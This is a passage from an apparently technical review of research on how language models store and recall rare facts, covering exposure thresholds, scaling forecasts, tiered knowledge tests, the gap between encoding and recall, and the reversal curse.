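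The length of the standstill grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Making some people appear much more often than others shortened it, but the model learned more slowly about the people who were rarely mentioned. A large model has presumably already passed this stage for common kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, so slow learning about rarely mentioned people is probably the bigger problem for rare facts.

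During the standstill, the model's guesses about people absent from the training text followed how common each answer was. Once it started to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident in wrong answers about people it hadn't seen, although less confident than it was about people it had trained on. That difference in confidence could help a model decide when to abstain.

When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented this.

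### Thresholds in mixed text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text, which is closer to real training, and found abrupt thresholds. In one experiment, they trained a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens that included 1.28 million biographies. When biographies made up 30% of the tokens, each appeared about 75 times and the model learned almost none of them. At 40%, each appeared about 100 times and the model got 80% of the details right.

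Passing 100 exposures wasn't enough on its own. When biographies made up 20% of the text and training ran four times as long, each biography appeared about 200 times, but accuracy stayed near zero.

| Share of biographies in the text | Exposures of each biography | Average gap between exposures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 320 million tokens | 80% |
| 30% | 75 | 430 million tokens | near 0% |
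| 20% | 200 | 640 million tokens | near 0% |

A smaller model, with 70 million parameters, learned almost nothing even after 3,000 exposures at a 20% share. Gu and colleagues attribute this result, which resembles the learnability threshold, to competition for the model's limited capacity. Using a bit of capacity to store a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. Using another bit for general web text lowers the loss less in a larger model, which has already learned the most useful patterns. A model therefore stores a fact only when it is frequent enough to lower the loss more than web text would with the same capacity.

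Suppose the loss on web text falls as 1 / N^a. The benefit of one more parameter then falls as 1 / N^(1 + a), and so does the frequency a fact needs:

threshold frequency = constant × 1 / N^(1 + a)

The quantization model gives the same formula for the frequency of the last quantum learned. To test it, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies with graded frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, against 1.28 predicted from the loss. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also checked three families of real models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models generally had lower thresholds in these families too, though the slopes differed between families.

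Competition for capacity may also explain why more training helped the model learn the useful facts despite the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments but helped so little here. Their junk biographies were too rare to learn, so they never took up much capacity, whereas web text is full of learnable patterns that do.

Thresholds are probably less sharp for real data. The invented biographies all had the same form and, in most of the experiments, the same frequency, so they reached the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect a more gradual rise for a more varied collection such as Wikipedia, because some facts are harder to learn than others.

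### What it would take to memorise Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, estimated how large a model would have to be to memorise all of Wikidata, the free database that supplies many of the fact boxes on Wikipedia. Wikidata stores information as triples, such as (SpaceX, chief executive, Elon Musk).

They trained models of up to 500 million parameters, mainly on real records of Chinese companies, with each fact appearing once per pass. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce 95% of them. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to small models correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger. Capacity also rose with more passes, steeply at first, and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. With fewer than 35 passes, the models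 reproduced almost nothing accurately.

Tests on Wikidata facts gave another straight line. Lu and colleagues extended it to estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, about 15 billion triples, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is roughly 67 parameters per triple. The biography experiments give a similar figure, since at 1 bit per parameter a 50-bit fact needs 50 parameters. The agreement is encouraging, but the line extends about 3,000 times beyond the largest model tested, and the estimate assumes the model learns nothing except Wikidata.

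In most of these tests, models saved no space when facts were redundant. Learning who runs a company didn't reduce the space needed to learn which company that person runs. A model that has to answer questions in both directions may therefore need to store many facts twice.

### Room for 40 billion facts

A model with a trillion parameters and 2 bits in each can hold 2 trillion bits. At 50 bits per fact, it has room for 40 billion facts:

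10^12 parameters × 2 bits ÷ 50 bits per fact = 4 × 10^10 facts

Fifty bits per fact is generous, because a whole invented biography takes less. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since there are about 500 plausible years. The 40 billion facts that would fit are nearly three times the 15 billion triples that Lu and colleagues report for Wikidata. Many of those triples hold labels and references, so Wikidata has fewer separate facts than triples. At 1 bit per parameter, the figure for 100 exposures, 20 billion facts would still fit.

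But a model can fill those places only with facts that its training text mentions often enough. Suppose the text has 30 trillion tokens and a tenth of them state facts of this kind. Each fact took about 20 tokens in the biographies of Gu and colleagues, so at that length the text would contain 150 billion mentions. Spread evenly, these would give 100 exposures each to 1.5 billion facts, already far below 40 billion.

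Real mentions are spread very unevenly across facts. In the earlier list of 10^12 facts with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*, the *k*th fact would appear about 5.3 billion / *k* times, and only the top 53 million facts would appear 100 times or more.

| Exposures a fact needs | Facts that get them | Share of the 40 billion places |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 million | 0.1% |
| 10 | 530 million | 1.3% |
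| 1 | 5.3 billion | 13% |

These numbers rest on assumptions rather than a count of facts in a real training set. If every token stated a fact, each number would be ten times higher. If frequencies fell off faster, with a Zipf exponent of 1.24 and an endless list of facts, only about 7 million facts would reach 100 exposures. Repeating passes over the text or rewriting rare facts in new words would raise the counts. None of these changes would yield nearly enough facts with 100 exposures each to fill 40 billion places.

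Storing 53 million facts at 50 bits each takes about 2.7 billion parameters if each parameter holds 1 bit, or 27 billion if only a tenth of the model's capacity is available for such facts. On these assumptions, models with fewer than 27 billion parameters are limited by space, and larger models are limited by the number of exposures.

### Why a larger model may need fewer exposures

Real models seem to keep improving on rare facts as they grow. Among the 93 open models that Li compared, scores on a set of mostly obscure questions kept rising with size up to 1.6 trillion parameters. If every model needed 100 exposures per fact, this improvement would stop beyond a few tens of billions of parameters unless larger models also got more training text. They often do, which may account for part of the rise. Still, if larger models needed fewer exposures per fact, that would fit both this result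 and the controlled experiments.

The formula of Gu and colleagues suggests how rare a fact a larger model might learn. Their model with 410 million parameters learned biographies that appeared once every 320 million tokens. A trillion-parameter model is about 2,400 times larger, so with an exponent of 1.15 its threshold frequency would be about 8,000 times lower, or one mention every 2.6 trillion tokens. That is about 12 exposures in a text of 30 trillion tokens. With the predicted exponent of 1.28, it would be about four.

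That is a very long extrapolation, and it probably gives too low a number. The formula describes when a fact is worth storing for a model that has had all the training it can use. A dozen widely spaced exposures may not be enough to store the fact, given the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured. For a trillion-parameter model, ten to a hundred exposures seems a reasonable guess, though no one has run the controlled experiment at that size.

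Other evidence suggests that size and exposure can partly substitute for each other. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word as either model size or the number of copies grew. Word-for-word copying isn't the same as knowing a fact, but *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in factual recall. Smith and colleagues asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to list scholarly references on 24 topics, and checked whether the references were real. A weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. They suggest superposition as the reason: with less interference, a weaker trace is enough for recall. But the number of publications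 on a topic is only a rough measure of how often a model saw any one reference.

How much the exposure requirement falls in practice depends on whether the training text grows too. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and keeps the text the same, the threshold frequency falls 14-fold, and so does the number of exposures at the threshold, so the model must learn each fact there from far fewer exposures. If the text also grows tenfold, the threshold frequency still falls 14-fold, but a fact at that frequency appears ten times as often as in the original text, so the number of exposures at the threshold falls only about 1.4-fold.

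## How much further into the tail do larger models reach?

To measure how far a real model's size makes up for a fact's rarity, researchers need to know how often the fact appears in hundreds of gigabytes of training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a way to estimate this for ordinary quiz questions.

### Counting documents

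Kandpal and colleagues identified the main person, place or thing in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. A program tagged every person, place and thing it recognised in 2.1 terabytes of training text, and the researchers then counted the documents that mentioned both members of each pair.

The result is only a rough estimate of the exposure count. In a manual check of one matching document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. If that proportion holds for rare facts, a question with ten matching documents has only three or four that state the fact. But simpler counts did worse. Among questions with fewer than five joint mentions, the number of documents that mentioned only the question's subject or only its answer had no relation to accuracy.

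The models they tested included BLOOM, a multilingual family with 560 million to 176 billion parameters from the research collaboration BigScience. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Even on questions about very common facts, with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

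People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. In a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained it again from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the model had learned the answers from those documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions with few relevant documents, because the original model had already got most of them wrong. The experiment is therefore little help in estimating how one extra mention of a rare fact affects accuracy.

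### A forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size, using questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, that had fewer than 100 relevant documents. A straight line explained 98% of the variation, and they extended it to estimate that matching people, or a strong question-answering system, would take more than 10^18 parameters. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10^15. They also note that the estimate varies between model families and question sets.

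Later models have done far better than this forecast implies. One group of questions in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes a question about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 84% of that group correctly with its reasoning mode on, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 95%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's size, but even the top of Li's estimated range, about 15 trillion parameters, is 67,000 times smaller than a quintillion. The comparison is loose because Li didn't count training documents for these questions, but the gap is so large that the forecast was almost certainly much too high.

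Performance still depends on frequency, though. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) sorts questions by a similar document count and reports that models answer the rarely documented ones much better when they can read a relevant training document.

Extrapolating from BLOOM was risky, partly because its models all learned from much the same few hundred billion tokens of text, and English made up only about 490 of the 1,600 gigabytes. The line therefore shows the effect of adding parameters while the text stays fixed, which may be small for a fact with a few dozen mentions. Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help either. They expected only small gains from a fivefold increase, and they found that mostly the same facts are common or rare across independently collected training sets. But developers have since increased the amount of text far more than fivefold.

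The target was also very high. The model in the forecast had no documents, but it had to match people who had the relevant passage to read and a question-answering system that could look up documents.

Finally, the gap between BLOOM and the target was wide and the line was shallow, so small changes in its slope greatly change the forecast. The forecast model size is 5.7 million times that of the largest BLOOM model, while the models on the line differ in size by a factor of only about 300. If accuracy had risen twice as fast per tenfold increase in size, the line would have reached the target at about 420 trillion parameters, and if it had risen three times as fast, at 31 trillion.

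### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li tested many more models, from 135 million parameters upwards. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because it rarely produced questions beyond its own knowledge. For harder questions, Li used Wikidata and publication records of computer scientists. Each question about a scientist asks for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

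Six "landmark" models determined the tiers. Five are open models with about 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one missed.

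The table gives the accuracy of four models on each tier and the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters across 93 open models.

| Tier | Example | Gain per tenfold parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7 points | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 14 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
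| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 | 51% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 30 | 26% | 57% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 | 3% | 22% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 | 1% | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Larger models know rarer facts. Open models start to answer half of tier 3 at around 10 billion parameters, half of tier 4 at a few tens of billions, and half of tier 5 at 300 to 400 billion. None answers half of tier 6.

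The tiers rank facts only approximately by rarity, because they depend on which facts six particular models answered correctly. For instance, the date of the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, two tiers above the date of Japan's Meiji Constitution.

Averaged over all seven tiers, accuracy rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line explains 91% of the variation between models. The 15.9-point figure is the average of the gains in the table. A test with only tier-4 questions would show a gain of 30 points, and one with only tier-7 questions would show a gain of 2.

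Scores on the hardest tiers also include some luck. SmolLM2-360M, with only 360 million parameters, scores 18% on tier 7, nearly as much as GPT-5.5. It is very unlikely to have stored that many facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to answer correctly. Naming a scientist's field correctly earns half credit even without a paper or co-author, so plausible guesses can add up. The 2-point gain in tier 7 is therefore weak evidence of any progress.

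### Rare facts about famous things

An entity's fame is an imperfect guide to what models know about it. For entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the average model correctly answered 73% of questions asking for a name but only 47% of those asking for a year. Among the most obscure entities, the gap was only 4 percentage points. Li points out that thousands of pages may mention a well-known bridge, but few give the year it opened.

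Accuracy also depends on the type of fact. At the same level of prominence, models did much better on the founding years of journals than on those of towns. Bibliographies are full of journal names and dates, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Similarly, citation counts and another standard measure of academic impact explained only about 35% of the variation in models' knowledge of individual computer scientists.

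This supports the idea that exposure to the particular fact is what counts. It also means the long tail includes facts about familiar subjects, so a user can't judge how risky a question is by how famous its subject is.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component routes each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion, called its active parameters, for each token, so it needs much less computation per token than an ordinary model of the same total size.

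Among the 41 such models in Li's test, total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active size explained 41%. The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the active sizes lie between 10 and 40 billion parameters, and such a narrow range makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, total size could plausibly matter more for facts, because a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens never use, provided the router selects that expert when the fact is needed.

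It is less clear whether experts store facts as efficiently as ordinary parameters. In Li's test, mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary models of the same total size. But Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models fell somewhat below the curve for ordinary ones on scholarly references. Neither gap is large compared with the differences between individual models. Developers can therefore add room for facts without increasing the computation per token proportionally.

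### Newer models of the same size

On reasoning tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. According to the proposed "Densing Law", the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every three and a half months. If this also applied to factual knowledge, accuracy on Li's test would rise by about 15 points a year for models of the same size.

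Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, not statistically distinguishable from zero. SimpleQA scores for ten models also hardly changed over time, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at constant size.

Li argues that reasoning is a procedure that developers can teach more efficiently, whereas an unpredictable date always takes the same number of bits to store. But the data don't rule out some improvement. At the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval, accuracy would rise by 4 points a year, about as much as from making a model 1.8 times larger each year. The scores may also understate newer models' knowledge, since many of these models decline to answer more often and Li's scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

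More training text may still help, despite the lack of a clear trend. Many developers were already training on trillions of tokens by late 2023, so most of the increase since BLOOM came before Li's series began. Much of the text added since then may have been code and mathematics, which contain few facts of this kind.

Some models score far from the average for their size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 75%, which Li's line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. Hermes 3, a modified version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored only as well as the line predicts for a model with 22 billion. These differences may come from the training text, how readily a model answers, or both. So Li's result describes the average, and one developer can still do much better than another at the same size.

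### Hidden floors and flawed questions

Li's paper first attracted attention for estimating undisclosed model sizes. If accuracy rises predictably with size, one can infer a model's size from its score. The original version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

Two outside researchers reran the published code and found that this number depended heavily on an undisclosed step. Each wrong answer lost a point, so a small model that guessed on nearly everything in the hard tiers should have scored well below zero there. According to the paper, negative tier scores were left unchanged, but the code set them to zero. This raised small models' averages and flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

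They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. Removing those questions and the floors lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They regarded even this result as evidence that the method is unreliable, rather than as a good estimate of the model's size.

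Li accepted the criticisms and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The revised version removes 89 flawed questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores can't be negative. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate still depends heavily on the scoring, varying from about 1 to 4.9 trillion across the combinations of penalty and floor in the revised paper.

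The findings about facts and model size held up better after the corrections. Accuracy still rose with the logarithm of model size, although the fit was looser. The two researchers also found no meaningful trend over time, whether they allowed for differences between developers, left out the open landmark models or changed the scoring.

### Is the straight line built in?

The straight line may be partly an artifact of how the tiers were defined, because the landmark models used to define them have sizes spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. By construction, the smallest landmark answers only tier 1 correctly, the next one answers tiers 1 and 2, and so on. The five open landmarks should therefore score 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7. A line fitted to those five scores rises by about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with the 16 that Li measured across all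 93 models.

So the overall slope mostly reflects how Li chose the questions. With twice as many questions in tier 4, the line would have bent upwards in the middle.

The way the tiers were built doesn't guarantee that other models will follow the same order, but the same tiers are mostly easy or hard for models from 19 developers. If each developer's models learned a different set of rare facts, a larger model from another company might do no better on tier 5 than a smaller one. The shared order is evidence that, across developers, larger models learn more of the same rare facts. But the results don't show how common the facts in each tier are, so we can't use them to calculate how fast the tail shrinks.

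Li also tries to derive the straight line from Zipf's law. The argument is that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff moves down the list, so accuracy should grow with the logarithm of size. But under Zipf's law the number of facts above a cutoff grows as a power of the cutoff:

number of facts more frequent than f = constant × 1 / f^(1/(1 + a))

If the Zipf exponent is 1 (*a* = 0), lowering the cutoff tenfold multiplies the number of facts above it by ten. Those facts' share of all mentions grows logarithmically, but Li didn't draw questions in proportion to mentions.

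Li's other explanation is more convincing. Accuracy within each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the seven curves rise at different model sizes, so their average is close to a straight line over a wide range. But the average is this straight only because of how the tiers are spaced.

### Recall of scholarly references

Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing topics independently of what any model has learned. They asked a total of 38 models for ten references per topic. The topics ranged from "health", with 8.5 million publications, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service compared each reference with publication databases, and another model judged whether it was relevant. Smith co-founded the company that runs the service, so the other four authors checked the service against human judgements. The service never accepted a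 fabricated reference as real, but it failed to confirm some real ones.

Small models' errors looked like a citation template filled in with repeated titles or names. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B named a first author Smith in all 24 topics. Larger models often cited a real paper correctly except for its year or journal.

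Across the 16 ordinary models, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and both logarithms are to base 10. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reference must be both accurate and relevant to score well.

The two coefficients imply that a topic with a tenth as many publications needs a model about twice as large to reach the same *z*. Log *S* falls by 1, which lowers *z* by 0.46. To restore *z*, log *P* must rise by 0.46/1.48, or 0.31, and 10^0.31 is about 2. When Smith and colleagues counted only whether the title matched a real paper, the coefficients were 2.08 and 0.52, which gives a factor of about 1.8.

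This factor of two looks far more favourable than the result of the controlled experiments, in which a fact ten times rarer needed a model about seven times as large. But even a small field has some well-known works, and the model can choose which ten to name. The two results would agree if the best-known papers in a field ten times smaller appeared about 2.3 times less often in the training text. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. The factor of two shouldn't be applied to single facts.

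Larger models also recall less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while those from the 405-billion-parameter version had a median of 806. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size cut the median to slightly under half. This probably understates how far large models can reach, because a request for ten good references tends to bring up famous papers first.

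### Fifty trillion parameters for the rarest topic

For the topic with 32 publications, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.43, against 0.90 for climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic as well. Their published formula allows a check. A quality of 0.90 requires *z* to equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.20, and log 32 is 1.505, so

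log P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × 1.505) / 1.48 = 4.52

That gives about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding in the published coefficients could raise this to 35 trillion at most, so it doesn't explain the difference from 50 trillion. But the difference matters little, because the coefficients are uncertain. Varying the model-size coefficient within one standard error, with the others held constant, gives answers from 18 to 65 trillion.

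The formula also predicts a score of 0.56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on this topic, which is higher than its actual score. Following the same curve from the actual score gives about 76 trillion parameters. Anything from 20 to 80 trillion seems compatible with the evidence, and even 20 trillion is more than ten times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The target is hard to meet because the model has to name ten accurate and relevant references, and a search of titles and abstracts finds only 32 works on the topic. Works on neighbouring topics may also count, however.

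### Why these estimates are so far below 10^18

Differences in training text and targets explain part of the gap between tens of trillions of parameters and a quintillion, but the shape of the curve may explain more.

On an S-shaped curve, accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the formula for references, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters is 1.48 × quality × (1 − quality), which is 37 points when quality is 0.5 but only 13 points when it is 0.1. If a model that scores 0.1 kept improving at its current rate, it would need six tenfold increases, or a million times the parameters, to reach 0.9. On the curve, it needs just under three, or about 930 times the parameters.

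A straight line through models that are still poor at rare facts can therefore overestimate the required size by a factor of a thousand. Li's fifth tier gives a real example. Llama 3.1 answered 3% of it correctly with 8 billion parameters and 22% with 70 billion. A line through those two scores would reach 64% at about 9 trillion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 64% with 671 billion. The models come from different developers and differ in more than size, but an S-shaped curve would produce an error in the same direction.

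Kandpal and colleagues' data showed no bend and fit a line almost perfectly, so it was easy to believe the trend was linear. In hindsight, BLOOM was probably still on the lower part of the curve for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

The same shape makes forecasts for the very rarest facts unreliable, and they can be too high or too low. Where all current models score close to zero, it is hard to tell from their scores where the steep part begins, or whether the training text contains enough mentions for it to begin at all. Lucky guesses and disagreements between sources make the scores even harder to interpret. Li, for example, had to correct the founding year of a Pakistani medical college because Wikidata gave 2015 and Wikipedia 2017. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) deals with such conflicts by accepting several verified accounts of a rarely mentioned fact. A model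 gets full marks only if it gives all of them and adds nothing false, so a model that has learned one version well can still miss full marks.

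## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored and not recalled?

When a model gives the wrong founding year for a town, the right year may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled. The first is a failure of encoding (storing a fact in the weights), and the second is a failure of recall (producing a stored fact when asked in an ordinary way). Accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for scaling because a larger model has room to store more facts but won't necessarily be better at recalling the ones it has.

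### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to tell the two failures apart. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

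In the encoding test, a model received the original passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had to continue it. In a second version, the passage ended with a question asking for the bassist's name. A model passed if it gave the right name in more than half of its eight attempts at either task.

The recall test consisted of four questions asked without the passage. Two direct questions named the band and asked for the bassist, the order in the original text. Two reverse questions named the bassist and asked for the band. One question in each pair kept close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other was more conversational. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four. The remaining four questions were multiple-choice versions.

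They asked the recall questions with and without thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They didn't allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might then work out a fact that it hadn't stored. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model has neither encoded the fact nor knows it.
- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
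- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model hasn't encoded the fact but gets it right with thinking, by deduction or a good guess.

### Stored but out of reach

In tests of 13 models, covering about 4.5 million replies, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts (95% for GPT-5 and 98% for Gemini 3 Pro). But without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled without it, and no more than about 20% of the facts that weren't encoded.

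| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Recalled directly, as share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | 0.5% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 33% | 7% | 24% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% | 74% |

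Inference without encoding makes up the remaining 1% or less. The models rarely refused to answer, so when they failed to recall a fact, they usually gave a wrong answer.

Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had encoded them. They used page views as a stand-in for rarity and compared the most visited fifth of pages with the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. In leading models, this recall gap was often above 25 points. Thinking narrowed Gemini's recall gap from 21 points to about 12.

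They conclude that the main obstacle is now recalling facts rather than storing them. In a blog post about the work, Calderon and Yona (2026) write that further gains in factual accuracy "may come less from scaling".

Encoding is more sensitive to rarity than the gaps in percentage points suggest, because nearly all the popular facts were encoded. Gemini 3 Pro was missing 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, so a rare fact was 11 times as likely to be missing. Among encoded facts, a rare one was only 2.4 times as likely to fail direct recall. If that pattern continues as facts get rarer, missing facts will soon outnumber stored facts that a model can't recall.

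### The reversal curse

Recall depends partly on the order in which the training text states a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could not then name the director when given the film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more likely than random words.

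This is less surprising given how models learn. Training on that sentence makes the film title more probable after Barrington's name, but doesn't make her name more probable after the title. Famous facts mostly avoid the problem because other sentences state them in the reverse order, but a fact mentioned only a handful of times may appear in only one order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the curse's persistence, even after training on trillions of tokens, to Zipf's law.

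In WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

A simpler explanation for the multiple-choice results is that a model choosing among four bands can recall each band's bassist and pick the band that matches, which requires only the original order, from band to bassist. Thinking may work the same way, by letting a model list possible bands and check each one. That would explain why thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. So the multiple-choice results show that models can use what they have stored to answer reverse questions, but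 not that they have stored the reverse association.

### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two prompts, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. These definitions are reasonable, because one success is evidence that a fact is stored, while someone who relies on a model needs it to answer consistently. But the difference in strictness widens the gap between the two scores.

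Without thinking, GPT-5 failed the full recall test on 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed the direct questions on only 17%. About half of these failures were therefore facts that it could recall in the original order but not in reverse. With thinking, it failed the direct questions on only about 5% of encoded facts, close to the 4% of all facts that it hadn't encoded. When thinking is on and questions follow the order of the source text, facts missing from GPT-5 are about as common as facts it has stored but can't recall.

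A second worry is that a model might infer the answer from the passage. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out facts that were easy to guess, and nobody could deduce Paterson's name from those of his bandmates. Answers such as places or musical genres are easier to guess. Gemma 3 1B recalled only 1% of the facts without thinking but passed the encoding test on 14%, and some of those passes were probably guesses.

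Inference can't explain most of the 95% for GPT-5, because with thinking it answered 84% of the facts without seeing the passage. But inference could explain some of the 12% counted as recall failures, since GPT-5's completions of the passages are the only evidence that it had stored those facts. If half of them were inferences, its recall failures would fall to 6% and its missing facts would rise to 10%. Testing models on passages about events after their training text ends would help estimate how often they infer the answer, because any correct completion would be an inference.

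Larger models store more facts and also recall a larger share of what they store. The largest Gemma 3 model directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the smallest, even though its additional facts were presumably harder. GPT-4.1 likewise directly recalled 69% of its encoded facts, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1-mini. Calderon and colleagues point out that recall failures in Gemma 3 rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest had encoded over five times as many facts, so it had many more to fail on.

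### How thinking brings facts out

Thinking helps models answer questions like "Who was the bassist?", which is odd because such questions have no steps to work through. In models trained to think, it made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, which suggests that it does more than vary the answers so that one is more likely to be right by luck. But when Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 to reason step by step, it more often got at least one attempt right and less often got nearly all of them right. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the models differ in other ways too.

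In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why thinking improves accuracy. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. On 1,000 checked questions from SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler, and 27.9% with the model's own thoughts.

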